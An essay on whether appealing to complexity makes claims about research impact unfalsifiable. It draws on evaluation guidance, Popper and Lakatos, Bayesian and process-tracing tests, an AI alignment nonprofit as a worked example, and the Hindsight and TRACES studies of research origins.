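# Does appealing to complexity make claims about research impact unfalsifiable?

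## What complexity means in claims about research impact

Organisations that fund or carry out research usually have to explain what good it does. A medical charity may say that its grants led to a new treatment, or a university may say that a study by its economists changed a tax law. An impact claim is a statement that some research caused, or will cause, a change outside the research itself. Many organisations add that these changes have so many interacting causes that nobody can sensibly set a target in advance or work out one project's share afterwards. Explaining an impact claim this way gives it a complexity framing. Critics say the framing makes the claims unfalsifiable, meaning compatible with every result anyone will observe. Its defenders reply that the usual alternative, which assumes that money leads directly to results, produces numbers that nobody has reason to believe.

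### One claim, described twice

In 2026, researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the research group Timaeus announced Resolution, a new nonprofit working on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave reliably as their developers intend. The founders hope to prove theorems showing that certain training methods make unsafe behaviour very unlikely, and then to "shift the practice of alignment" towards methods backed by such theorems. This is an impact claim because much of that practice belongs to AI companies, over which Resolution has no authority.

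One way to describe the plan is with a logic model, a diagram or table that links inputs, activities, outputs, outcomes and impact in sequence. The *Magenta Book*, the UK Government's central guidance on evaluation, has a version with four boxes, and the contents of Resolution's announcement fit into them fairly easily.

| Stage | What belongs there | Resolution's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and activities | Money, staff and the work they do | A first fundraising goal of $100–150 million, 40–80 staff within two years, theory and experiments that AI tools speed up |
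| Outputs | What the work produces | Theorems about training methods, experimental results |
| Outcomes | Early and medium-term results | AI companies change how they train their models |
| Impact | Long-term results | Good grounds for confidence, before anyone trains a superintelligent system, that it will be safe |

A theory of change is a statement of how and why an activity should lead to its goal, including the assumptions behind it. A logic model is a diagram of that theory. OECD/IsDB's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024) defines assumptions as the conditions that must hold for one stage to bring about the next. Resolution's plan depends on a large assumption between outputs and outcomes. The founders do not expect to prove their guarantees for neural networks, which are what companies actually build, so the theorems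 must remain a useful guide where their premises are false. Some research funders want a written theory of change. AISI received more than 800 applications to its alignment fund, and its staff worked with the 101 shortlisted applicants to sharpen their theories of change.

The same plan looks different under a complexity framing. Resolution's founders say they are putting several lines of research under one roof because they expect them "to interact and mix". One of their examples concerns debate, a training method in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. Game theory might show that the debate has a safe, stable outcome, but learning theory is needed to determine whether training ever reaches it. Neither result is much use without the other. On this description, the four boxes leave out the main benefit, which comes from interactions between projects that nobody can list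 beforehand. The founders do not use this as a reason to avoid targets, but another organisation easily could.

Such an organisation would probably rely on two terms from the study of complex systems. Emergence refers to patterns in a whole system that arise from interactions among its parts and are hard to foresee from the parts alone. Bicket, Christie and colleagues' *Handling complexity in policy evaluation*, a supplement to the British guidance, gives social norms and queues as examples. Nonlinearity means that effects are not proportional to their causes. The supplement's example is a six-week weight-loss programme that had an effect, while a similar three-week programme had very little. If the relation had been proportional, the shorter programme would have given half the benefit.

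Both properties make it harder to say who caused what, and evaluators distinguish attribution from contribution. Suppose an AI company changes its training methods after its engineers read a Resolution theorem, see a competitor's experiment and receive a letter from a regulator. Attribution means estimating how much of the change the theorem caused, compared with what would have happened without it. Perhaps the company would have made the same change eight months later. The theorem need not be the only cause, as OECD/IsDB note. Contribution means saying that the theorem was one of several causes, without saying how much of the change it caused. A contribution claim is easier to support because it doesn't require that estimate, but a funder learns less from it for the same reason.

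### The charge and the reply

If AI companies train their models in 2032 much as they did in 2026, a defender of Resolution's research can say that its effects take longer than six years. If the companies have changed course in a direction that nobody at Resolution proposed, the defender can call the change emergent. If they have adopted something close to Resolution's methods, the defender can call that a success, and if a competitor's work explains the change equally well, the defender can say that causes are always shared. Any of these answers might be true, but together they cover every possible outcome, and a useless research group could give the same ones. They therefore don't help a funder decide which group deserves the next grant.

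Appealing to complexity is a bigger problem when an organisation uses it to explain missing results but still claims credit for breakthroughs in its annual report. The organisation is then using two standards of proof, because if failures can't be traced back to the research, neither can successes.

Resolution's founders acknowledge that all of their bets could fail, and that they are not confident automated research will work in time. They also intend to look for obstacles that show alignment to be difficult, and to publicise them loudly if obstacles are all they find. This is respectable science, since a proof that a method cannot work is useful. But it means the organisation would be doing its job whether the news was good or bad, so a sceptical donor might want to know in advance what a disappointing result would look like.

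The defence of appeals to complexity starts from what happens when funders expect research to lead to impact by a direct, predictable path. British research councils used to require applicants to describe the future impact of work they had not yet done. In *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact*, Chubb and Watermeyer interviewed senior academics in the UK and Australia to find out how this affected the people who had to write the statements. The Conversation's *Academics admit feeling pressure to embellish possible impact of research* quotes interviewees who spoke of "charades", "made up stories" and predictions that were "virtually meaningless". Applicants do not know what they will find, let alone who will use it. Reviewers cannot tell an honest guess from a bold one, so the bold one tends to win in a competition. A contributor wrote in LSE's *Works of fiction* (2020)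 that reviewers who score such statements are judging guesses, with no evidence of impact. UKRI, the umbrella body for the councils, announced that year that it was suspending the requirement.

The other half of the defence is that people who must show numbers drift towards work that produces them. In the 1990s the British health service introduced waiting-time targets and extra money. Waits fell significantly, but Bicket and colleagues report that in some places managers met the targets through new screening and reporting practices while patients waited almost as long overall. A research director under similar pressure would have an incentive to fund workshops and short papers rather than work on a ten-year problem. Andrew Natsios, a former head of the US aid agency, called this habit "Obsessive Measurement Disorder" and argued that it kept money from the most transformational kinds of aid.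 Barder and Ramalingam quote his complaint at length in *If development is complex, is the results agenda bunk?* and largely share it.

The interviews are good evidence that many researchers do not believe the predictions they write. But applicants make these predictions before any research has happened, so an invented prediction is not evidence either way about whether anyone could find out afterwards what the research had changed.

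### What evaluators make of the word

BetterEvaluation's *Complexity*, part of an online guide to evaluation methods, acknowledges that some people dismiss complexity as a "trendy" term for avoiding accountability and planning. It distinguishes two situations that the term covers. Some programmes simply have many components, with long causal chains and several agencies involved. For these, it still recommends a logic model, with data on what worked for whom. Other programmes involve emergence, meaning that partners and aims change along the way, so evaluators need to record unexpected outcomes as well as planned ones. An organisation that calls itself complex because it runs thirty projects at once therefore cannot use that complexity to justify dropping its logic model.

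In *Unpacking Complexity*, a talk to the Danish evaluation society, the French evaluator Thomas Delahais (2025) asked whether complexity had become "the perfect scapegoat", blamed when policies fail, when they are hard to evaluate, and when nobody uses the evaluations. He thinks people often use it as an excuse. He also thinks his profession exists because of complexity, since good design would be enough if careful preparation could deliver results. By his count, between a quarter and a third of the articles that the journal *Evaluation* publishes each year now have complexity or systems in the title or keywords, but he doubts that practice has changed much to match. He is just as wary of the opposite error, in which an evaluation creates an illusion of certainty about something that cannot be known.

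In one of his own evaluations, Delahais could have used the excuse but did not. In 2012 a main funder of CIFOR, an international forestry research centre, called it useless and threatened to stop funding it. CIFOR asked Delahais and a colleague to assess how two decades of its research had affected forest management in the Congo Basin. War and international trade had also mattered, and CIFOR was probably not the main cause of any change. The evaluators started from changes in how people managed the forest and collected about fifty claims from CIFOR staff, policymakers and others about how the research had contributed. They merged these into five broad claims and tested them in national and sectoral case studies, looking each time for better rival explanations. They found seven cases in which CIFOR's contribution was necessary or sufficient for the change. Delahais concluded that CIFOR could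 now show its funders it had played an important role in slowing deforestation. That seems a generous reading of seven cases, in a study CIFOR had requested with its own budget at stake. Still, the evaluators used a procedure that could reject claims, and they apparently rejected most of them.

Another worry is that evaluators who appeal to complexity often do not know what they mean by it. Jonny Morell, writing for the European Evaluation Society, complains that they use it as a metaphor. He compares calling a programme complex to announcing that one will analyse data with statistics, which is true but does not indicate how. Chris Mowles (2014) reviewed the literature in *Complex, but not quite complex enough* and found mistakes in both directions.

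Some writers treat the complexity sciences as one theory, although they are a loose family of models from mathematics, chemistry and computing. They then draw conclusions that none of the models supports, such as that evaluators ought to be inclusive and share information. They often cite a 1987 computer simulation of birds. Each simulated bird follows three rules: match the speed of its neighbours, head for the thickest part of the crowd, and keep an even distance from other birds. The birds form a flock, although no rule mentions one. Management writers inferred that leaders should set a few simple rules and let emergence happen. Mowles, following the organisational theorist Ralph Stacey, objects that the simulated birds flock for ever and never do anything new because they are identical and obey perfectly. People differ, and can misread even the simplest rule.

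Other writers claim too little for complexity by applying it to only one kind of problem. They distinguish simple problems, like following a recipe, from complicated ones, like sending a rocket to the moon, and complex ones, like raising a child. Mowles finds the rocket a strange example of a merely complicated problem, given Apollo 13 and the Challenger disaster. He thinks all human interaction is complex. He understands emergence as the interweaving of many people's intentions, and thinks it happens as much in tightly planned programmes as in loose ones.

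This view is more radical than the one most evaluators hold. I think it hurts organisations that appeal to complexity, though one might expect it to help them.

If everything people do is complex, complexity cannot be a reason to exempt one research institute in particular from evaluation, because the same reason would apply to a vaccination campaign or a bus timetable, and people evaluate those. Mowles asks evaluators to be more humble about causes and about repeating a success elsewhere, but he does not ask them to stop judging.

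### From complex to unaccountable

Arguments about research impact often make two unsafe inferences: that because the world is complex, nobody can predict what research will do, and that because nobody can predict this, nobody should have to answer for it.

A complex system can be predictable. A textbook example is a rule for how a population changes from year to year. If x is the population as a fraction of its largest possible size, next year's x equals r · x · (1 − x), where r sets the rate of growth. The rule is nonlinear, because doubling x does not double the result. With r at 2.8, a population that starts anywhere between 0 and 1 settles at about 0.64. With r at 3.2, almost every starting population ends up alternating between about 0.51 and 0.80. With r at 4, two populations that start at 0.200 and 0.201 are at 0.96 and 0.45 after nine years. The same equation therefore allows accurate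 long-range forecasts when r is 2.8 or 3.2 but not when it is 4, a feature of such models that Mowles also describes.

Emergent patterns can also be familiar. Nobody designs a queue, but any shopkeeper knows roughly when one will form. A funder who cannot say which of fifty grants will matter may still have reason to expect from earlier rounds that a few will. Some research effects surely are like the population with r at 4, but an organisation that says so about its own work needs to give a reason specific to that work, beyond calling it complex.

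Unpredictability does not remove accountability either. Accountability means having to answer to someone for the use of money or authority, with consequences. For public managers, OECD/IsDB include a duty to explain what they did, why and how, and to justify or explain costs and negative results. People can do this even for results they did not foresee. Barder and Ramalingam, writing during a dispute over results in aid, say it is "the wrong conclusion" that complexity makes assessment senseless. They would free aid workers from following a fixed plan and hold them to account for the results they achieve or fail to achieve.

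In a comment under Hertz and colleagues' post, Marcus Leroy raised the difficulty that if donors cannot tell what would have happened without them, judging by results may reward luck. Hertz and colleagues accept that embracing uncertainty unsettles the established idea of accountability, and want funders and the people they fund to redefine it together. That is sensible as long as the new definition still makes it possible to find that somebody was wrong.

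Another of Delahais's cases shows that effects can be checked afterwards even when the forecasts were poor. Promoters of the high-speed railway between Paris and Bordeaux had promised economic development, tourism and lower emissions. Reviews of such projects usually look at little beyond traffic, but five years after the line was completed, the regional council of Nouvelle-Aquitaine asked for a study of all its effects. The evaluators collected claims from the press and turned them into questions they could check, such as whether new residents or investors had driven up house prices. They found that it was mostly investors, who had bought in anticipation. The line had very little effect on local development. Its climate benefit was much larger than expected, because flights between the two cities became unprofitable and legislators then banned them. The council, which was negotiating for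 a second line, found these results too nuanced. The evaluators came under attack over the robustness of their work, and the report came out once the contract for the new line was signed.

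## When an impact claim can be shown wrong

The promoters of the Bordeaux railway promised that it would bring local development, so evaluators could test that claim, and they found that the line had done little for development. If the promoters had said only that the line would help shape the region's future, the evaluators would have had no specific claim to test.

In 1919 the philosopher Karl Popper was helping the psychologist Alfred Adler with social work among children in Vienna. Popper (1957) recalled in *Science*, a lecture on the origins of his ideas, that he told Adler about a case that didn't seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler immediately explained it by inferiority feelings, though he had never seen the child. Popper began to suspect that the theory would fit anything. Under Adler's theory, a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it may need to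 prove that he dares to commit a crime, and a man who dies trying to save the child may need to prove that he dares to attempt a rescue. If the theory explains both men equally well, we can't test it by observing what they do.

Einstein had taken a risk that Adler had not. His theory of gravitation implied that stars close to the sun would appear shifted slightly away from it, by an amount astronomers could calculate beforehand. They checked this during an eclipse in 1919, and photographs that clearly showed no shift would have refuted the theory. Popper concluded that a theory is scientific only if it is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would refute it. Confirmations count only if the theory could have failed, and a theory is better the more it rules out.

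Popper did not think every unfalsifiable theory was false, and he accepted that Freud and Adler had seen things of considerable importance. An impact claim that nobody can refute may also be true, but a funder can't use later events to find out whether it is.

Popper also noticed that soothsayers make predictions so vague that they can hardly be wrong. If Resolution predicted that its research would make AI safer, its prediction would be that vague. It could be shown wrong if it instead predicted that, by the end of 2030, at least one large AI company would have changed how it trains its models because of a Resolution theorem, although somebody would still have to decide what counts as large.

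### Why one failure settles so little

If no company has changed anything by the end of 2030, the theorems may still have been useful. The prediction also depended on engineers reading them, on the resulting methods being affordable, and on no competitor offering something easier. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that physicists always face this problem, because an experiment tests a group of assumptions together and a bad result does not show which of them to give up. The American philosopher W. V. Quine later extended the argument to everything people believe.

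People can nearly always rescue a theory from contrary evidence, and sometimes they are right to. When astronomers found Uranus departing from the path predicted by Newton's laws, they kept the laws and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling it. They calculated where that planet had to be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune close to that spot. Mercury also departed from its predicted path, and astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan. Nobody found it, and Einstein's general theory of relativity eventually explained Mercury's orbit without it.

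The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that Popper had ignored how stubborn scientists are. In his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) argued that every theory faces facts it cannot explain. The moon's motion, for example, already contradicted Newton's theory when Newton published it. Scientists protect the few laws at the centre of a theory by adjusting the assumptions around them. Lakatos judged a theory, including these adjustments, by whether it goes on to predict new facts that turn out to be true. He argued that Marxism failed this test. Marxists had predicted that workers would grow poorer and that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrialised society. They explained why neither happened, but Lakatos said their explanations were "cooked up after the event" and predicted nothing new.

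Lakatos's test also works on claims about research impact. *Credible Explanations of Development Outcomes* (Befani, 2021) describes an evaluation of whether a toolkit for analysing cities in crisis had influenced the municipal government of Amman. The toolkit came from the International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED), a research institute in London. The evaluators found that IIED had published it a month after the city published the strategy it had supposedly influenced. Further inquiry suggested an explanation that would rescue the claim, which was that the toolkit had influenced the strategy while still a draft. If so, somebody must have used the draft before the strategy came out. The evaluators learned that a refugee organisation had used it to plan some research, and that the strategy included recommendations from that research. They then obtained the interview protocols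 for the research, which matched the draft toolkit.

This rescue passes because it led the evaluators to check documents that might not have matched. But the claim became much narrower, going from influence on a city government to influence on the interview questions behind a set of recommendations.

Lakatos's view partly supports organisations that ask for more time. He thought critics should be lenient with young research programmes, which may take decades to produce any predictions. He also thought it isn't dishonest to stay with a failing programme as long as its record is public. A funder with a five-year budget can't wait decades, but it can ask whether any of the excuses it has heard so far led to a prediction that came true.

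### How far an observation should move a funder

Popper's criterion treats a theory as refuted or not refuted, while most evidence about research impact is a matter of degree. An engineer half remembers a paper, or a policy resembles a report. Befani, who develops evaluation methods, therefore uses Bayes' rule, a formula for changing a probability in the light of evidence. Let p be the probability that a funder gives to a claim beforehand. Let a be the probability of making some observation if the claim is true, and b the probability of making it if the claim is false. After the observation, the probability of the claim should be

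p · a / (p · a + (1 − p) · b)

The likelihood ratio is a divided by b. If a equals b, the ratio is 1, the formula gives back p, and the observation is not evidence for or against the claim. For an unfalsifiable claim, every possible observation has a ratio of 1.

The formula also shows why an organisation can't take credit for successes while refusing blame for failures. If a result is more probable when a claim is true than when it is false, then its absence is less probable when the claim is true. So a claim that no result could count against can't be supported by any result either.

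Suppose a funder gives a probability of 0.3 to the claim that a piece of alignment research will change how AI labs train their models. A year later, lab staff are citing the papers. Lab staff cite many papers, so the probability of these citations might be 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.8 if it is false. The funder should then raise the claim's probability from 0.3 to about 0.33.

Suppose the funder finds, by a date it set in advance, that a lab has changed its training method because of the work. The probability of this finding might be 0.4 if the claim is true, since the change could come later or in secret. It might be 0.05 if the claim is false, since a lab may politely credit the work for a change it would have made anyway. The likelihood ratio is 8. Finding the change raises the funder's probability that the claim is true from 0.3 to about 0.77, and not finding it lowers that probability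 to about 0.21.

These numbers are guesses, which is a weakness in a dispute about invented numbers. Befani deals with this by using ranges and carrying them through to the result. Suppose the 0.4 could be anything from 0.2 to 0.6, and the 0.05 anything from 0.02 to 0.10. Within those ranges, finding the change always raises the funder's confidence in the claim, to between 0.46 and 0.93, and not finding it always lowers that confidence, to between 0.15 and 0.28.

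Doing without numbers isn't obviously safer. Befani describes an experiment in which people drew balls from a bag that was either mostly red or mostly blue. After eight reds and four blues, their average estimate of the probability that the bag was mostly red was 0.7. The correct probability was 0.97.

Many evaluators prefer four tests from process tracing, which explains a single case by looking for the traces each possible cause would have left. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) illustrates them with a Sherlock Holmes story in which a racehorse vanishes and its trainer dies. A straw-in-the-wind test gives only weak evidence, such as a dog that did nothing in the night, which suggests that it knew the intruder but proves little. Failing a hoop test eliminates a suspect, but passing it doesn't establish guilt. Passing a smoking-gun test establishes guilt, but a suspect who fails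 it may still be guilty. A doubly decisive test can both establish guilt and eliminate a suspect. Collier later endorsed treating the tests as points on a continuous scale, and each corresponds to a pattern of a and b. The table applies them to the claim that a theorem changed one lab's training method, starting from 0.3 each time and using made-up probabilities.

| Test | Evidence | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | New probability if found | New probability if not found |
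|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Lab staff cite the paper | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Hoop | The training team knew of the theorem before the change | 0.98 | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Smoking gun | A stray memo gives the theorem as the reason | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Doubly decisive | Full minutes of the decision give the theorem as the reason | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

The label depends on the assumptions as well as the evidence. In Collier's example, a surgical knife on the dead trainer is a smoking gun if such knives are extremely rare, and a straw in the wind if they are only slightly unusual. The table also suggests why organisations like success stories. Looking for smoking guns carries little risk, since failing to find one lowers confidence in the claim by only a few points. A funder who wants to know whether a claim is false should ask for hoop tests.

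Complexity doesn't prevent an impact claim from being tested. Befani, D'Errico and colleagues (2016), in *Clearing the fog*, accept that no estimate of a net effect can capture everything behind a change of policy. They propose testing whether a clearly defined process took place. In their case, the original claim was that a conservation network led by IIED had influenced Uganda's wildlife authority, which nobody could test as it stood. They instead tested whether the network's research had traced illegal activity in a gorilla park to local anger over how the park's money was shared out, whether the network's chairman had then written to the authority asking it to raise the local share of each tourist's permit fee from $5 to $10, and whether someone who belonged to both bodies had pushed the change through.

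Any part of that could have turned out false. In IIED's *Taking a more rigorous approach to evaluation* (2017), Befani says confidence in some parts was not very high, because the evaluators could not reach people who might have given stronger evidence. The evaluators were an internal IIED team, as D'Errico, Befani and Booker note in *Influencing policy change in Uganda*. They had a reason to be generous, so their limited confidence is more believable than high confidence would have been.

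### Ways to protect a claim

An organisation can push the likelihood ratio towards 1 without saying anything untrue, most easily by leaving the date out of its claim. If the claim allows labs to change their training at any time in the next century, seeing no change by 2030 is almost as probable if the claim is true as if it is false.

An impact claim can also fail to specify an outcome. Befani's example is the statement that a programme had benefits, which is nearly impossible to refute because even a disastrous programme probably benefits somebody. A claim can appeal to nonlinearity and still specify an outcome. On Think Tanks' *Say it with confidence* describes an approach to policy research that emphasises nonlinearity but tells teams to look for changes in the behaviour of people they deal with directly.

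An organisation that has named an outcome can still count other good changes as successes. In a growing field, some good change is likely whatever one institute does. If the probability of such a change is 0.95 when the impact claim is true and 0.90 when it is false, seeing one raises a funder's probability that the claim is true from 0.3 to 0.31.

The last move is to extend the deadline after missing it. Experts in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's study used "off on timing" as one defence of their failed forecasts, according to a summary by CXO Advisory, an investment research site. The excuse is sometimes true, but the funder should still count the missed deadline as evidence against the claim. If each new deadline has the same chance of being met as the original, 0.4 if the claim is true and 0.05 if it is false, three misses in a row lower the claim's probability from 0.3 to 0.21, then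 0.15, then 0.10. An organisation that asks the funder to return to 0.3 after each miss is asking it to ignore that evidence.

### Multiplying guesses

Arithmetic supports the complaint that logic models produce baseless numbers. Suppose a model has five steps between a grant and its impact, and a funder gives each step a probability of 0.5, given that the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all five happen is 0.5⁵, or about 3.1%. That figure is given to a tenth of a percent, even though the funder probably chose 0.5 because it had no idea how likely each step was.

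If each of the five steps might have any probability from 0.3 to 0.7, the product of the probabilities could be anywhere from 0.24% to 17%, a roughly seventyfold range. Reporting 3.1% would be false precision, because the evidence doesn't support such an exact estimate.

A single chain may also be the wrong model. If the research could reach its goal by four independent routes, each with a 3.1% chance, the chance that at least one works is about 12%. With the same uncertainty about every step, that chance ranges from 1% to 52%. Correlation also changes the estimate. If success at the first step raises the chance of each later step to 0.8, a single chain has a 20% chance of success. If the four routes share their first four steps and differ only in the last, the chance that at least one works falls to about 6%.

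None of this justifies withholding a number. A range from 0.24% to 17% is honest, and it can still be shown wrong. If a funder applied it to a hundred similar and unrelated projects and forty succeeded, the range would be far too low. If thirty projects all failed, the bottom of the range would look more accurate than the top, since that result has a probability of about 93% if each project has a 0.24% chance of success and less than 0.5% if each has a 17% chance. A funder who makes one large bet has a harder problem, because a single failure is likely at either end of the range and so gives little evidence about which end is closer to the truth. That funder needs to test the steps separately.

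### What a nonlinear theory can rule out

A toy model of forest fires, like the rule for population growth, shows how much a nonlinear theory can predict. Each cell of a large square grid holds a tree with some fixed probability and is otherwise empty. One tree catches fire, and the fire spreads from each burning tree to any tree directly north, south, east or west of it. Focardi, Bagnoli and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Physics of Complex Systems through Videogames*, had secondary-school students in Florence look for the density of trees at which about half the forest burns. The fire soon dies out when trees are sparse and burns nearly everything when they are dense, with the change at a density of about 0.59, the percolation threshold.

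This is nonlinear, and it is also emergent, since the number 0.59 doesn't appear in the rule for a single tree. Yet the theory makes predictions that could easily fail, and anyone with a laptop can check them. On a large grid, a fire should stay small at a density of 0.50 and burn almost the whole forest at 0.70.

The theory also specifies that prediction gets hard close to the threshold, where repeated runs at the same density give very different results. This perplexed the students, who had expected the same answer every time. *Sad complexity*, an essay on how people misuse the science, gives the example of a fire that burns 10% of the trees at a density of 58% and 71% at 59%. Those exact figures can't be assumed to hold for other runs, because results vary so much near the threshold.

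The threshold depends on the details of the model. On a triangular grid it is exactly one half, according to *Near-critical avalanches in 2D frozen percolation and forest fires* (2021). Tests of the theory with real fire have given mixed results. *A review of wildland fire spread modelling, 1990-present 3* (2007) describes an experiment with matches placed at random on a grid, whose results the theory could not reproduce quantitatively. A much larger experiment found a threshold that matches the theory's prediction for fire that can also reach second neighbours.

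Specialists also catch one another's mistakes. In a related model, trees grow back and lightning starts new fires. In *Critical Behaviour of the Drossel-Schwabl Forest Fire Model*, Grassberger simulated this model on grids of up to 65,536 cells a side. The results suggested that regularities reported from smaller simulations were spurious and that earlier researchers had greatly underestimated the density of trees.

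A defender of the complexity framing could answer that research is more like history than like a grid. Collins's *Why prediction is pointless* quotes a passage from Tetlock's book in which radical sceptics hold that nobody can pick out the influential acorns before the oaks have grown. That may well be true of single grants, but a funder who expects a few of fifty to matter can still give a date by which they should. An institute that expects its influence to grow slowly and then suddenly tip can say what must reach what level before that happens. Otherwise, it can keep extending the deadline by saying the tipping point hasn't come yet.

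### Claims that nobody has tested

Some of the claims that people call untestable are untestable in principle. If an institute says that the world would have been worse without it, in ways too diffuse for anyone ever to trace, then any observation is equally likely whether the claim is true or false. A funder shouldn't count this claim as a reason to support the institute, though there may be other reasons to do so.

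A claim can also be falsifiable but not yet testable. Einstein's prediction about starlight was falsifiable before anybody had photographed a suitable eclipse. Nobody can directly check whether Resolution's methods would make a superintelligent system safe until somebody builds one, which may be too late to be useful. It is sensible to ask for something people can check sooner, such as whether the methods work on existing models.

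Often, though, the people making a claim could test it and have declined to. For example, an institute with two hundred former fellows working at AI labs could ask them whether its research had changed anything, and whether they can prove it. If it never asks, the claim is untested because of that choice, not because of complexity. Refusing to check may even be evidence against the claim. Suppose that institutes whose claims are true refuse such checks 30% of the time, and institutes whose claims are false refuse 60% of the time. A funder who thought the claim had a 0.3 probability of being true would then lower that to about 0.18 after a refusal. The refusal is weak evidence if the check would cost a researcher's salary, and much stronger evidence if it would take an afternoon.

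Some organisations do check whether their impact claims could be wrong. 3ie, which investigates whether evaluations of development programmes affect policy, learned that a 2015 Indian government report had mentioned one of its studies on pollution. It did not count this as an impact, because the new regulations differed from what the study had recommended and officials sometimes cite research to justify what they already wanted to do. It claimed an impact only after finding that other decision-makers had cited the study in their policies years later. They may also have been justifying what they already wanted to do, so the case is less secure than 3ie suggests. For each claim, 3ie staff list the evidence they would expect to see if it were true (hoop tests) and the evidence they would love to see (smoking guns), and colleagues review the list. The method can show only that a study contributed,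 so a funder can't use it to work out which of two studies did more.

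## Tracing successes back to research: Hindsight, TRACES and British impact case studies

3ie starts with one study and looks for its effects on policy. In the 1960s, two American government agencies paid for studies that started with technologies that already worked and traced the research behind them. Each study counted how much of that research had come from scientists with no practical aim. The share was almost zero in Hindsight but more than half in TRACES.

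### Twenty weapons systems

Between 1945 and 1963 the US Defense Department spent about $10 billion on research in science and technology. Some critics thought the department could cut that spending and rely on research that civilian agencies such as NASA were already funding. In 1965 the department set up a study of what its research had produced. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969) describes the study, which covered twenty weapons systems and pieces of equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a howitzer, a cargo aircraft and two sea mines.

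Teams of scientists and engineers, mostly from the department itself, compared each system with the one it had replaced. When they found something new, they asked its users where the idea had come from, then asked that source the same question, and so on until they reached whoever had started it. They counted "events", each of which was a new idea together with the work that first tested it. The howitzer needed only five to seven events, including a way of making better steel and a way of welding aluminium, while the step from Minuteman I to Minuteman II took about fifty.

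The teams had roughly three months for each system. They documented 710 events, which they thought was between a third and a half of what a more thorough search would have found. They classed 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science, and nearly all the science had been done with a practical problem in mind. Undirected science, done to extend knowledge, accounted for 0.3% of the events, or about two.

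The department had also wanted an index of the return on its research spending but never got one. Raymond Isenson, the army colonel who directed the project, gave reasons that Delahais or Mowles would recognise. More than 80% of the events had found a use in more than one weapon, so nobody could say which weapon should bear the cost. The advances in a weapon also worked together, so their separate values could not simply be added up. *Project Hindsight*, a summary that Sherwin and Isenson published in *Science* in 1967, likewise attributes improvements to the combined effect of many innovations. This is a complexity framing, but Isenson did not use it to claim success and reported that the project had failed to meet the objective of producing an index.

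The event dates could also show that earlier assurances had been wrong. Before work began on the Bullpup missile, the Lance missile and the C-141 aircraft, the department was told that the necessary knowledge was already available, but the teams found that it was not. About 41% of the events behind Lance happened after its development had started.

But people remembered the finding about undirected science. An early version of the report, which circulated among federal agencies in 1966, said that recent undirected research had contributed very little. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds a great deal of such research, and the White House science office expressed concern. The department then rewrote the passage to say that recent science had contributed most when it was oriented towards a purpose. According to the National Academies, Congress and the armed services reacted quickly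 to the preliminary findings, and controls on defence research tightened in the late 1960s and early 1970s. The final report, which included a long chapter on the method's weaknesses, did not come out until October 1969.

### Five innovations

The NSF funded its own study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). TRACES selected five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (compounds used in computer memory) and matrix isolation (a technique for studying unstable molecules by trapping them in a frozen gas). For each innovation, it charted the major research and development events that had led to it, then sorted them into research with no practical mission, research with a practical mission, and development.

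About 70% of the events were non-mission research. This research peaked between twenty and thirty years before the innovation, and some of it dated from the 1850s. The chart for ferrites, for example, starts with work on the chemistry of crystals.

| | Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Defense Department | National Science Foundation |
| Sample | 20 weapons systems and pieces of equipment | 5 civilian innovations |
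| Earliest events | About 1945, or 1935 for some science | 1850s |
| What counted as an event | A new idea and its first test, if the older system had not used it | A major step in research or development towards the innovation |
| Share from research with no practical aim | 0.3% | About 70% |

### Why the answers differed

The time window explains a lot of the gap. Polaris was ready in 1960. If the undirected research behind it had also peaked twenty to thirty years earlier, most of it would date from the 1930s, which is further back than Hindsight's teams generally looked.

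A cut-off date can greatly reduce the share of events credited to undirected research. Suppose an innovation depends on 100 events, 70 of which are undirected research. If the cut-off removes nine-tenths of the undirected events, because they are old, and a tenth of the others, 7 undirected events and 27 others remain. The undirected share falls from 70% to about 21%, although the history of the innovation hasn't changed. Isenson wrote that nobody could draw a valid conclusion from Hindsight about the long-term value of undirected research, since so many of the important events fell outside its period.

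But 21% is still a long way from 0.3%, so other choices must have mattered too.

Project Hindsight counted only what was new since the previous weapon, so it missed knowledge that both generations shared. Both Minuteman missiles depended on Newton's laws, for example, so the laws counted for neither. Isenson thought that undirected science contributed mainly through this kind of knowledge, which engineers had learned as students or looked up in handbooks. He also doubted that anybody could have invented the transistor without knowing some quantum mechanics.

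The design of TRACES, by contrast, favoured non-mission research. TRACES stopped counting once an innovation had appeared, which left out later engineering. Two of its five innovations, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, are tools for scientists, so it isn't surprising that curiosity-driven research produced them. The two studies also used different categories. Hindsight classed developing a new material as technology, whatever the motive, whereas the NSF might have counted the same work as non-mission research.

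Both studies also reported shares of a simple count, in which the transistor counts the same as a welding technique. Isenson defended this by pointing out that a transistor would be little use in a missile's computer if the other parts were bulky, leaky and powered by lead batteries. He was right that the missile needed all of them, but that doesn't make them equally valuable. If engineers could have replaced the welding technique within a few months, but would have waited ten years for a substitute for the transistor, then the transistor was far more valuable. Attribution depends on that comparison, which neither count includes.

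The counts were careful, however. Two teams studied the Mark 46 torpedo separately. One investigated almost 40% more events, but its list included about 90% of the other team's events, and the two lists had nearly the same breakdown by funder and by cost. Other teams following Hindsight's rules would probably have got similar percentages. If they had all started from 1850 instead, they might have agreed just as closely on a very different answer.

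Each sponsor got a result that suited it. The NSF learned that undirected research was essential. The Defense Department learned that it had directly funded 85% of the events, though it had paid for only about 60% of the country's research in those years, and it said it would keep asking for the money. This doesn't show that anyone cheated, since a department that wants to know what its post-war budget achieved has a good reason to start in 1945, and a historian of the electron microscope has a good reason to start much earlier. But the sponsor's interest influenced the question, and therefore the period studied, which strongly affected the answer in a way that readers couldn't have seen from the percentages alone.

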